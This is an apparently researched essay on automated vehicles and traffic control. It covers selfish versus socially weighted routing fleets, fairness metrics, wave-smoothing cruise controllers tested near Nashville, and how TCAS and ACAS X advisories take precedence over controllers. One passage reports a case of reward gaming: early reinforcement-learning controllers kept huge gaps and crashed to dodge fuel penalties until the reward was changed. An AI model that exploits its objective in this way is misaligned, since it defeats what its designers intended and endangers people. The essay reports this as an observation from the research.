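Even the selfish fleet saves human drivers 15 minutes each, because it keeps half its cars off the fast road to stop them delaying one another. If each automated car minimised only its own time, all 50 would take the fast road and every trip would last an hour. The social fleet produces the lowest total travel time, but a company could have trouble selling that service because passengers would get there sooner by driving themselves.

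Simulations of real street networks give less clear-cut results. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small Hungarian town, then replaced 377 of them with automated cars that learned by trial and error. Each car had its own objective and did not communicate with the others. The table shows how average travel times changed for four of the six objectives tested.

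| What each automated car minimised | Automated cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own time | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Its own and everyone's average time, equally | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Everyone's average time | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Nothing (it maximised human drivers' time) | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

Selfish cars crowded onto the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. The harm to human drivers was small on average, but it varied by origin and destination, and some drivers got faster trips. Cars that tried to reduce everyone's average travel time increased it by 7%, probably because one car barely changes the average and so learns little about the effect of its own choices.

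In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) give each automated car a measure of how much it delays other vehicles. After each simulated day, their software reruns the day once for each automated car, with that car removed, and records how much the other vehicles' travel times change. Each car then minimises its own travel time plus w times the delay it caused, where w is a social weight.

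A test on the road network of Ingolstadt, Germany, used 1,035 vehicles, 40% of them automated. With selfish cars (w = 0), human drivers' trips took 1.7% longer than before the automated cars arrived. With w = 0.1, the increase was 1.1%, and the automated cars were no slower than selfish ones. Doubling w to 0.2 reduced the increase for human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points, and the time saved across all vehicles fell from 0.9% to about 0.4%, slightly less than with selfish cars. The overall figures varied by about 0.4 points between runs, so the benefit to human drivers at w = 0.1 is better established than the changes in the total.

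The 414 automated cars require about four million reruns, which take a lot of computation, so Psarou and colleagues tried giving the social objective only to the tenth of the cars whose choices affected traffic most. Human drivers' trips were still 1.5% longer than before. The selected cars became 0.2% slower than the human drivers they had replaced, while the other automated cars were 4.2% faster. So the passengers in about 40 cars gave up their entire speed advantage for a small benefit to everyone else, much like the drivers on the slow road.

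The human drivers in Ingolstadt also kept their old habits throughout, whereas real drivers would react to the new traffic. Yi and Wei analyse networks where drivers do react. They prove that altruistic cars, which try to minimise everyone's total travel time, never increase it when the choice is between parallel roads, but can increase it on more complicated networks. In one example, altruistic cars take a slow direct road to relieve the others, but human drivers then change their routes and gain less than the altruistic cars lose. As a result, total travel time rises as the share of altruistic cars grows from zero to about 5%. A city should therefore test altruistic routing on its own network before requiring it.

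Self-interested choices can also benefit everyone. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) trained each automated car to choose lanes solely to maximise its own speed. In their simulations, the automated and human-driven cars tended to separate. Automated cars can follow one another more closely, so grouping them frees up road space. For example, if automated cars need 35% of the road to maintain their previous speed and human drivers need 55%, the remaining 10% can make both groups faster. This result doesn't apply directly to route choice, but it shows that a social weight isn't always necessary.

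### Fairness between human and automated vehicles

Equal travel times are a poor test of whether a system is good for people. *Collaboration Between the City and Machine Learning Community is Crucial* (2025) simulated 22 human drivers choosing between two routes and found two stable patterns. In both, all drivers had equal travel times, but only one pattern minimised the total. When drivers choose freely between the two roads, their travel times are equal, but each of them spends an hour in traffic.

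A similar problem comes up at junctions. Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025), in *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, describe a controller that sets signal timings and assigns vehicles to lanes. Its cost function is a weighted sum of delay, safety violations and unfairness, which they define as

F = |d_H − d_A| / max(d_H, d_A)

where d_H and d_A are the average delays of human-driven and automated vehicles. If human drivers wait 30 seconds and automated vehicles 20, F is 0.33.

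In simulation, human drivers waited 6.9% less under the new controller than under a rival learning method, and automated vehicles waited 15.9% less, but the ratio of human to automated delay was 11.2% higher. The new controller is therefore less fair as measured by F, and a large enough weight on F would favour the rival, even though both groups wait longer under it. However, the experiment may not be good evidence about fairness penalties, because the reward in the published training procedure includes delay, throughput and safety but not fairness.

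A better baseline is how long human drivers waited before the automated vehicles arrived. Requiring that human drivers wait no longer than that would allow improvements that help automated vehicles more than human drivers, but it would rule out the selfish fleet in Ingolstadt. The limit should apply to each neighbourhood separately, since the Csömör results show that an average can hide large differences between trips. Otherwise a planner could meet it by speeding up traffic in one part of town and slowing it down in another.

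## Smoothing traffic with a few automated cars

Automated cars can affect other people's trips without changing anyone's route. On a crowded motorway, the drivers behind an automated car can't go faster than it unless they change lanes. Researchers have tried to use this to remove stop-and-go waves, in which traffic slows or halts and then speeds up again for no visible reason. The automated car holds a steadier speed, so the people behind it drive more steadily too. They receive no instruction they could refuse, and most probably never notice the car's effect on their driving.

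### How a light touch on the brakes becomes a jam

Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and one driver slows to 13. The driver behind her takes two seconds to notice and slow down, so his gap shrinks by 4 metres. If he likes to stay 1.25 seconds behind, the gap he wants shrinks by only 2.5 metres at the lower speed. He is now 1.5 metres too close, so he slows to 12 for a second and a half to restore the gap. The next driver has to respond to a drop of 3 metres per second instead of 2, and the drop keeps growing down the line until someone has to stop. Cars leave the front of the slowdown while others join the back, so the slowdown travels backwards along the road.

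Traffic waves can form without an accident or a narrow stretch of road. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 22 cars drove around a ring 230 metres in circumference. Small variations in speed grew as they passed from car to car until they formed a wave.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

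Traffic researchers often simulate human drivers with the Intelligent Driver Model. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead, and the speed Δv at which it is closing that gap:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)))

Here s\* is the gap the driver wants. The term with v₀ stops her accelerating once she reaches the speed she prefers, and the last term makes her brake when the real gap is too short. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, used these values:

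| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Preferred speed on an empty road | 35 m/s |
| T | Time gap to the car ahead | 1.24 s |
| s₀ | Gap when standing still | 2 m |
| a | Maximum acceleration | 1.3 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 2 m/s² |
| δ | How late the driver eases off as she nears v₀ | 4 |

In the model, a driver following another car wants a gap of 14.4 metres when both are travelling at 10 m/s. If the car ahead suddenly slows to 8 m/s, she wants 20.6 metres and brakes at about 1.4 m/s². The delay comes from the time she needs to change speed, as the model has no separate reaction time.

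A line of cars is string-stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from one car to the next. Let Aₙ(ω) be the size of car n's speed swings when the traffic ahead speeds up and slows down with frequency ω. String stability then means that

Aₙ₊₁(ω) / Aₙ(ω) ≤ 1 for every ω.

For small disturbances in a model of this type, the condition becomes

k_v² + 2k_v k_Δ ≥ 2k_s

where k_s is how much harder a driver accelerates for each extra metre of gap. The other two terms are how much she eases off for each extra metre per second of her own speed (k_v) and of closing speed (k_Δ). Drivers who respond strongly to the gap but weakly to speed therefore make waves grow.

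With the values in the table, cars travelling at 10 metres per second fail this test, because the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 0.36. Waves that repeat about every 40 seconds grow fastest, by roughly 1% per car, so a fluctuation of 1 km/h grows to 2.6 km/h over 100 cars. At 25 metres per second, the left side is 0.13 and the right side is 0.10, so the same drivers damp disturbances. Jang and colleagues chose unstable values on purpose, to reproduce the waves of congested traffic.

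Automating cars doesn't by itself smooth traffic. Ameli and colleagues say that ordinary adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set gap, makes traffic waves worse because it is string-unstable, meaning that small changes in speed grow as they pass back through a line of cars.

### One steady car

Suppose the car in front alternates between 20 seconds at 12 metres per second and 20 seconds at 4 metres per second. A car that holds a steady 8 metres per second falls 80 metres further behind in the fast phase and catches up in the slow one. It covers the same distance in the same time, and because the gap absorbs the changes in speed, the cars behind it can also drive at a steady 8 metres per second.

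If each ordinary car makes the wave 1% larger, an automated car that only halved the wave would cancel the growth across about 70 ordinary cars. Researchers therefore hope that a small percentage of automated cars could be enough, but the calculation assumes that nobody changes lanes.

Stern and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. People drove 21 cars around a single-lane ring until waves formed, and then one of the cars switched to automatic speed control. Jang and colleagues describe the controller, called FollowerStopper. It drives at a chosen speed unless the car ahead is too close, and that threshold depends on how fast the gap is closing. If the car ahead is 3 metres per second slower, the controller begins to slow gradually when the gap is down to 15 metres and commands a stop at 7.5 metres.

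That one car reduced the variance of speeds on the ring by 50% to 80%. It also cut fuel use by up to 40% and raised throughput, the number of cars passing a point per hour, by up to 15%. The estimated fuel saving depends on how it is calculated. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) lists a saving of 15% for the same controller on the ring, based on the US government's emissions model.

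Smoothing was also easier and more valuable on the ring than it usually is. The ring had only one lane, so no one could cut into the gap. Ji and colleagues add that ring-road experiments had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as real traffic, and that all the cars stayed below 30 miles per hour. A 40% saving in those conditions is weak evidence of how much smoothing would save on an ordinary commute.

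### The MegaVanderTest

The CIRCLES Consortium, a group of universities and carmakers, ran an open-road test called the MegaVanderTest on Interstate 24 near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 100 test cars drove 22,752 miles over 1,022 hours in total. They were ordinary models with extra electronics costing less than 3% of the car's price. Each had a trained driver who steered and could switch off the speed control. Along 4.2 miles of the road, 276 cameras tracked every vehicle, including those not in the test.

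*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the control system as having two layers. The upper layer, a speed planner on a central server, combined commercial traffic data with the position and speed that each test car sent every second. The commercial data gave average speeds for stretches of about half a mile and arrived about three minutes late, so the planner had to estimate current traffic conditions before sending out target speeds.

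The lower layer was a controller in each car, which combined the target with the car's own measurements. In the 97 Nissans, it electronically pressed the cruise control buttons. It could change the set speed and choose a gap of about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds, while the manufacturer's system kept the car from hitting the one in front.

Jang and colleagues trained the Nissans' controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulator and adjusts its behaviour to raise a score. The simulator replayed drives recorded on Interstate 24, with a line of Intelligent Driver Model cars behind the automated one. The first controllers opened huge gaps to save fuel and crashed to avoid further penalties. The researchers then made the score depend on the average fuel use of the automated car and the 24 cars behind it. The crashes stopped, but the controller still kept the largest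 gap allowed. It left a reasonable distance only after they added a penalty for large gaps, since without any limit on the gap, a car saves the most fuel by staying parked.

The final version switched between two controllers at 60 miles per hour, because the one that worked best in congestion would have slowed free-flowing traffic by more than a quarter. In simulations with 4% of cars automated, it changed traffic as follows:

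| Simulated traffic | Fuel per mile | Throughput | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go wave | −17% to −23% | +2% to +3% | −2% |
| Bottleneck | −3% | +15% | +9% |
| Free flow | No real change | +2% | No real change |

In another simulation, based on a congested drive on Interstate 24, miles per gallon rose by 9%, according to the paper's conclusion. All these savings come from simulations in which the other drivers follow a formula.

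### What happened on the road

An important weakness of the live test was that automated cars made up a smaller share of traffic than in the simulations. Nice and colleagues estimate that the test cars made up 2.0% to 2.7% of traffic on the last day, and that at most 58 of them were controlling their speed on the inbound road at once. On the ring, one car in 21, or 4.8%, was automated.

Jang and colleagues could not measure the total effect, because nobody knows how the same mornings would have gone without the test cars. Traffic differs too much from day to day for a simple comparison, and the weather was bad on the only morning when most of the fleet used neither the new controllers nor standard cruise control.

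They instead compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest active test car. Close behind a test car, speeds varied less and vehicles used less fuel. On the last morning, a combined measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic was 29% smaller within 300 metres of a test car than between 300 and 600 metres.

This fits the theory, but there are other possible explanations. Vehicles close behind a test car were also slower on average, and the fuel measure was consumption per second. A slower car usually burns less fuel per second even if it uses just as much per mile. The test cars also were not spread at random. They kept to three assigned lanes, and their drivers switched the controllers off before leaving the motorway, so the vehicles behind an active car may have differed from the rest in ways unrelated to smoothing.

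Lee and colleagues also looked at individual waves. One shrank as it passed two active test cars, grew as it passed four inactive ones, and shrank again when it reached several active cars. They call this an anecdote, which seems fair, since waves also grow and shrink on their own. The test cars did not remove all the waves, and Lee and colleagues had not expected so few cars to do so.

The result from live traffic is therefore inconclusive. The effect may have been real, but the test cannot show how large it was. Ji and colleagues list a 12% to 16% cut in carbon dioxide from field data for the reinforcement-learning controllers, but any such figure has the same problem, because nobody knows what would have happened without the controllers. *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*, from Vanderbilt University, one of the partners, says that one equipped car could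 influence up to 20 surrounding cars. That claim also needs care, because 20 is about the number of other cars on the ring.

A better test would run for months rather than days and switch the controllers on only on randomly chosen mornings. The cars could be on the road every morning, so that the only difference was how they drove.

### Gaps and the people who fill them

Ji and colleagues estimated how much fuel smoother driving could save on Interstate 24. They used camera data from 40 weekday mornings in 2024 to reconstruct more than 500,000 trips. For each trip, they calculated a smoother version with the same start, end and travel time. The smoother car could never get ahead of the original or fall more than a set distance behind it.

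They set that limit because, in field experiments, other drivers moved into large gaps and impatient drivers behind followed too closely. Earlier designs needed gaps of up to 320 metres. With a limit of 160 metres, a passenger car could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by an average of 10% to 14%, depending on the lane. With a limit of 32 metres, it could still cut them by 6% to 11%, which is most of the benefit. Heavy trucks could cut theirs by 26% to 32% at the 160-metre limit.

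These are estimates of what is possible. The calculation uses the whole trip in hindsight, while a real controller has to predict what traffic will do next. It also assumes that nobody cuts in. But it counts only the smoothing car's savings and leaves out any benefit to the cars behind. On the worst day, when an incident had closed several lanes, the average saving was only 2.5% because the slowdowns were too deep to smooth within a reasonable gap.

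Drivers who cut in use up the space that was supposed to absorb the wave. At 10 metres per second, a car and its gap take up about 19 metres of lane. When a driver moves in ahead of the steady car, the steady car has to drop back by that distance to restore its gap. This delays everyone behind it by about two seconds, or about ten seconds if five cars cut in.

The driver behind therefore has some reason to be annoyed. She sees 80 metres of empty road and other people using it to get ahead of her. Even without cut-ins, the deployed controller lowered average speed by about 2% in the simulated stop-and-go wave, which adds about 15 seconds to a seven-mile trip. In return she brakes less and burns less fuel, but she can't see how much worse the drive would have been without the controller. If she changes lanes to escape, she may start a new wave, since lane changes are a well-known cause.

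Drivers of the test cars also had objections, which led the team to keep the controller's set speed between 15 miles per hour below the car's recent average and 5 above it. The controllers were active only 38% of the time on 16 November, but 78% the next day. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to drivers' growing comfort with the system and more reliable communication with the server. The second reason is doubtful, because Jang and colleagues noted in their log for 17 November that the speed planner was responding slowly or not at all.

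Switching the controller off before an exit was reasonable, because the driver knew she was about to leave the motorway where the controller was meant to smooth traffic. But these drivers had been hired and trained to use it. People who buy such a car may switch the controller off more often, because most of the fuel it saves could be other people's. They may be especially likely to do so if the driver behind is flashing his lights.

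### How other drivers respond

There is still little direct evidence on whether people change their driving near automated cars. Nice and colleagues argue that researchers cannot model other drivers' reactions effectively and have to test on real roads. Most recent studies still simulate the human drivers. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru, 2026), for example, uses the Intelligent Driver Model for every human driver. Replacing all the simulated drivers with automated cars raised road capacity by 7.5%. Fuel efficiency was 29% better above 50 km/h but only 2% better below it, where most stop-and-go driving happens.

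A simulated driver like this never gets impatient and never learns that one kind of car always makes room. The lane changes that Chung and colleagues extracted from Waymo's recordings are better evidence because real people made them, but they don't show whether people become bolder once they recognise an automated car. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) approaches the question with game theory, linking individual drivers' decisions to cut in with overall traffic flow.

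The MegaVanderTest was unlikely to reveal such learning because it lasted five days and the test cars looked like any other Nissan, Toyota or Cadillac. If smoothing cars became common and easy to recognise, drivers might learn to use the gaps in front of those cars for passing. The benefit per smoothing car would then fall as their number grew.

Automated cars can also end up cooperating without communicating with each other. Jang and colleagues simulated a line of 200 cars in which every twentieth was automated. Each automated car reacted only to its own surroundings and the speed planner's targets. The first ones opened the largest gaps, and later ones needed less room because the wave that reached them was already weaker. Fuel efficiency across the whole line improved by 13%. Similarly, in lane-changing simulations by Chen, Li and Zhang, cars that each pursued their own speed sorted themselves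 into groups that helped everyone.

Such cooperation may not arise on its own. A car that slows to absorb one jam can create another behind it. *Suppressing secondary shock waves in jam-absorption driving via string-stable support vehicles* (2025) proposes using additional cars to damp these new waves. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) treats the problem as one of mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested choices lead to a good result for the group. Neither approach explains why a driver would pay for a feature that mostly helps strangers.

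### Influence without command

A web page about the project's speed planner, *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, calls the test cars "our Border Collies". The comparison is apt, since a sheepdog moves a flock by where it stands and how fast it approaches. It also shows why the method might bother people. The trained drivers had agreed to take part, but the thousands of commuters around them, whose driving the system was trying to change, had not.

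The commuters lost little autonomy. Nobody overrode their decisions, and they could still brake, leave the motorway or overtake. The test cars stayed out of the leftmost lane, so a driver who disliked following one could usually move into that lane. The method also didn't depend on deceiving anyone, because drivers keep their distance from a steady car for the same reason they do from any other car in front of them.

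Any way of driving in heavy traffic affects other people. Someone who follows closely and brakes hard causes stop-and-go waves for everyone behind, also without their consent. Ji and colleagues trace the idea of absorbing jams by leaving a gap to an amateur's website from 1998. If a human driver may leave a gap to help the people behind her, it is hard to see why an automated car should need their permission to do the same.

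A coordinated fleet has far more power than one considerate driver. Lee and colleagues point out that their speed planner can work towards any objective its operators choose. A company could use the same design to hold back other traffic so that its own cars arrive sooner, like the competitive fleets in the route-choice simulations. A fleet could also drive side by side across every lane so that no one could overtake, which would let it dictate the speed of the traffic behind rather than just influence it.

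*A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (2025) treats jam-absorbing driving and variable speed limits, which change with traffic, as two ways to suppress stop-and-go waves. People slowed by a smoothing car may not know that there is a policy to complain about. A variable speed limit looks more intrusive because it restricts everyone, but drivers can read the sign and know which authority to complain to.

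Telling drivers about the smoothing cars need not spoil the effect, since a steady car limits the speed of the car behind it whether or not the driver behind knows why. Disclosure might encourage some people to cut in, which gives operators a reason to keep quiet and is an argument for requiring disclosure by law. Road signs could announce that smoothing cars are in use, and the operator could publish their objective, the largest gap they leave and the average delay to other drivers. A rule keeping at least one lane free of smoothing cars would protect people who don't want to follow one.

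The Nashville team took some care over its effects on bystanders. Ameli and colleagues describe an early plan to send all 100 cars around one loop, which would have added about 176 cars an hour to a junction where 355 were already turning left. The team expected long queues, so it split the fleet between two routes. Jonathan Sprinkle, one of the project's leaders, told CiTTi Magazine that the roadside cameras do not capture number plates or the people inside vehicles.

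That seems sufficient for a five-day experiment with such small drawbacks. A permanent fleet would need stronger justification, because it would slow the same commuters every morning for savings that no one has yet measured on a real road.

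## Whose instruction wins in the air

The commuters behind a smoothing car receive no instructions, but an airline pilot can receive two conflicting ones within seconds, one from an air traffic controller and one from software on her aircraft. Since a collision in 2002, the rules have required her to follow the software. The US government's new AI tool for planning routes has much less authority, because local staff may refuse its advice.

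*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of protection against collisions. Planners keep routes apart in advance, for example by giving eastbound flights odd altitudes and westbound flights even ones. Controllers then separate aircraft by radio. If both layers fail, an onboard system acts in roughly the last minute before a potential collision. On most airliners this is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). US regulators required it on large aircraft after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. They wanted a safeguard that worked independently of controllers and guided the crew directly.

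### From detection to advisory

TCAS sends out radio signals, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply automatically. The time a reply takes gives the other aircraft's distance, and the reply itself contains its altitude. TCAS measures danger by the time left until the two aircraft are closest. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a formula that amounts to

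τ = (r − 9/r) / c

where r is the distance in nautical miles, c is the closing speed in knots (never taken as less than 6), and τ is in hours. Two airliners ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 36 seconds. An aircraft 3.1 nautical miles away and closing at 20 knots would need more than nine minutes to arrive, but the formula gives 35 seconds. The term 9/r makes slow neighbours count as urgent when they are close, since they could turn towards the aircraft with little warning.

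When another aircraft becomes a possible threat, the crew hears a traffic alert prompting them to look for it. If the danger grows, they hear a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb, descend or level off. TCAS uses only vertical manoeuvres because airliners generally manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally and can stay on their route while climbing or descending.

To choose the advisory, the software projects a standard climb and a standard descent, and picks the direction that leaves more height between the aircraft at their closest point. Then it looks for the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that still leaves the required gap. Both projections assume that the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then responds with a constant acceleration.

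Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 25 seconds from their closest point, and the required gap is 400 feet (122 metres). An advisory not to climb would not change either aircraft's path. If one pilot waits five seconds and then takes three more to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, she passes 461 feet below the other aircraft, which is enough. Each further second of delay reduces the gap by 25 feet, so a pilot who waits eight seconds falls short of the required 400 feet.

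If both aircraft have TCAS, their systems coordinate so that the aircraft do not dodge in the same direction. Every transponder has a fixed address, and the system on the aircraft with the lower address selects its advisory first. It sends the other system a message, "do not climb" or "do not descend", and that system selects from the remaining advisories. In the example, one aircraft descends, the other climbs, and the gap grows to 922 feet.

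The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, expects pilots to respond within five seconds of a first advisory and within 2.5 seconds of any later one. The controller must let them follow the advisory until they report that they are clear, even if this means moving many other aircraft out of the way.

Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one of two aircraft had it, and by a factor of about 62 when both had it and both crews responded. Most of the extra protection therefore depends on both crews following the software's instructions, even though neither can see the other's instruments.

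### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS advised the DHL crew to descend and the Bashkirian crew to climb. The DHL crew descended. The Bashkirian crew also descended, following the controller's earlier instruction instead of the advisory. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

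Smith and colleagues note that the jets would have separated if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller's instruction might also have worked if the DHL jet had stayed level. Instead, one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, so both jets descended. In the worked example, two aircraft that both descend are each 461 feet lower after 25 seconds and still at the same height.

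Before the accident, it was unclear whether a controller's instruction or an advisory took precedence. The investigators recommended that pilots be required to follow advisories unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and that they never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Regulators then made compliance compulsory. The accident also contributed to a new version of TCAS that can reverse an advisory partway through an encounter.

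The controller usually has far more information than TCAS about the weather, the other traffic and where everyone is going. But in the last half-minute before a possible collision, hardly anything matters except the two aircraft's positions and rates of climb, which their systems track directly. TCAS can also give both crews compatible instructions at once, while a controller has to speak to them one at a time. A rule that sometimes picked a slightly worse manoeuvre would still be better than leaving each crew to decide which instruction to follow.

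### The pilot's final authority

The pilot may still depart from an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, for example because there is high ground below. US flight rules also give the pilot in command final authority over the operation of her aircraft, and allow her to break any of those rules as far as an emergency requires. She may have to justify herself afterwards.

Ignoring an advisory is much less dangerous than manoeuvring in the opposite direction. If the pilot in the example stays level instead of descending as advised, the other aircraft's climb still produces a gap of 461 feet. If she climbs at the same rate as the other aircraft, the gap is zero. A pilot who distrusts an advisory can therefore often refuse it without undoing the other crew's avoidance manoeuvre, as long as she does not manoeuvre against the advisory.

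False alarms are one reason to keep this discretion. TCAS relies on radio messages whose sender it cannot verify. In simulations of its successor, ACAS X, Smith and colleagues triggered alerts in 44% of attacks with a fake aircraft, and the alerts moved the real aircraft by an average of 590 feet. They also cite a simulator study of 30 pilots, which found that crews who think the system is malfunctioning are likely to restrict it to traffic alerts or put it on standby. Both settings block true advisories as well as false ones, so frequent false alarms can undermine a rule that pilots must obey advisories.

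### How pilots respond

The five-second assumption is optimistic. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011) reports that studies have found pilots' responses vary widely, and that pilots rarely carry out the recommended manoeuvre perfectly. In commonly quoted figures from the Boston area, only 13% of responses met the designers' assumptions, 64% complied partly, and in 23% the pilot moved the opposite way.

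The 23% may be less alarming than it looks after Überlingen, because many of these pilots may have been flying visually with the other aircraft in sight. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS gives many unnecessary alerts in the crowded airspace around airports, where some pilots keep their distance by eye. A pilot who can see the other aircraft passing safely below her has information the software lacks, and good reason not to descend. But she could be looking at the wrong aircraft, and the percentages don't show how often that happened.

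Collisions are too rare for most of those moves to have been dangerous. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for passenger and cargo jets at about one collision per 650 million flight hours, or roughly one every nine years at today's level of traffic. But controllers and route planning also contribute to that record, so it cannot show how well TCAS would work if it had to rely on the responses seen around Boston. The Boston figures are also well over a decade old and cover a single region, so while they are good evidence against assuming perfect obedience, they are weak evidence of how often pilots disobey today.

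Lee and Wolpert model an advisory as one piece of evidence that a pilot weighs alongside her instruments and the view from the cockpit. Their simulated pilot considers a limited number of manoeuvres, samples some possible outcomes of each and picks the manoeuvre with the best average outcome. The more manoeuvres and outcomes she considers, the closer she comes to the best choice. She also predicts what the other pilot will do, but usually reasons only one or two steps deep. She may assume that he acts out of habit, or that he expects her to act out of habit.

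A pilot's best response to a TCAS advisory depends on whether she expects the other pilot to follow his. If she thinks he will descend when TCAS has told him to climb, she may do better by disobeying too. A firm rule that pilots follow TCAS gives her less reason to second-guess him, which makes obedience safer for both.

A manufacturer can avoid slow or partial responses by having the aircraft fly the manoeuvre automatically, as Smith and colleagues mention some already do. This is one of the easier overrides to defend, like the system that takes over a fighter aircraft about to hit the ground. But automatic flight makes a false advisory more dangerous, because the aircraft starts to move before anyone has questioned the advisory.

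### ACAS X plans for slow pilots

TCAS makes a single forecast, which assumes that the pilot responds after exactly five seconds. Katz and colleagues say that such fixed forecasts can lead to bad results when people behave differently, and that this was a factor in the Überlingen collision. The rules in TCAS are also so entangled that even a small change needs extensive analysis. At the start of the 2010s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began supporting a replacement, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). The version for airliners can issue the same advisories as TCAS but chooses them differently.

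ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table. Each entry describes a situation by five quantities: the difference in height, each aircraft's rate of climb, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The entry lists an expected penalty for each possible advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest penalty.

Engineers calculate the table backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For the step just before it, they work out where each advisory could lead and average the penalties for those outcomes, weighted by likelihood. They use those averages to calculate the step before, and so on. A collision carries a very large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one. In this model, the other aircraft changes its rate of climb at random, and the pilot's delay is also random, with a fixed chance at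 each step that she starts to respond.

Suppose a pilot has a one in five chance of responding each second, so she takes five seconds on average. After five seconds, 33% of pilots have still not responded, and after ten, 11% have not. Suppose also that she must begin her manoeuvre at least 15 seconds before the closest point.

| Advisory issued | Too late if she always takes 5 seconds | Too late if her delay is random |
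|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds before the closest point | 0% | 11% |
| 20 seconds before the closest point | 0% | 33% |

Under the assumption that pilots respond in five seconds, waiting until the 20-second mark to see whether the danger passes adds no risk. With random delays, waiting triples the risk that the pilot responds too late. But alerting early interrupts many pilots who were never in danger. If 2% of such encounters are true collision courses, and the system could tell which ones by the 20-second mark, the early alert is the better choice when a collision is judged more than about 220 times as bad as an alert. The designers who set this ratio therefore also decide how often pilots get needless alerts, and too many could make pilots less willing to obey.

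Planning for uncertainty sometimes means waiting to act. Katz and colleagues show that when two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same height, it can be better for one to wait until it is clear whether the other will pass above or below. When no manoeuvre could prevent the collision, the table recommends none. The system also allows for errors in its sensors by averaging the costs over all the positions the aircraft might be in.

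ACAS X consults the table repeatedly during an encounter. If the pilot has not responded, the next lookup uses the aircraft's actual height and rate of climb, not those it would have had if she had complied. This makes the system more tolerant of slow pilots. But it models their response as a random delay, which poorly describes a crew who do the opposite of its instruction because a controller told them to. ACAS X therefore still depends on the rule that its instructions take precedence over the controller's. It coordinates with other aircraft as TCAS does, partly because both systems will be in use for many years.

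Predicting what the other aircraft will do also requires data. To test ACAS X, researchers built encounter models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Some models link the two aircraft's movements, because a controller who turns one often turns the other. Developers can then test the software in many simulated encounters, including ones chosen to reveal its most likely failures.

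### SMART's advice and who may refuse it

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) works on the first layer of protection, hours before two aircraft could meet. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford agrees that controllers keep the airspace safe, but calls the system "woefully unorganized" because no facility can see the whole national picture (OPB, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, 2026). According to Travel Tomorrow, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in April that a controller could receive a notice to adjust a flight path an hour and a half or two hours before a conflict, rather than 15 minutes.

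The FAA launched SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three main airports around Washington, and extended it nationwide on 10 November. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes how the software's recommendations reach local facilities. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where there will be too many aircraft. Specialists in Washington review the results and send recommendations to the FAA's command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act on them.

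Accounts differ slightly on who can refuse. Pope and Ryan both write that local management decides, while Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, gives the decision to local air traffic controllers. The difference matters to a controller who thinks a new route will overload her sector. If only her manager can refuse it, she has to persuade him or cope with the traffic.

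The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a planning layer that helps the agency and airlines agree on routes and departure times before flights leave. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA has said SMART cannot take over an aircraft.

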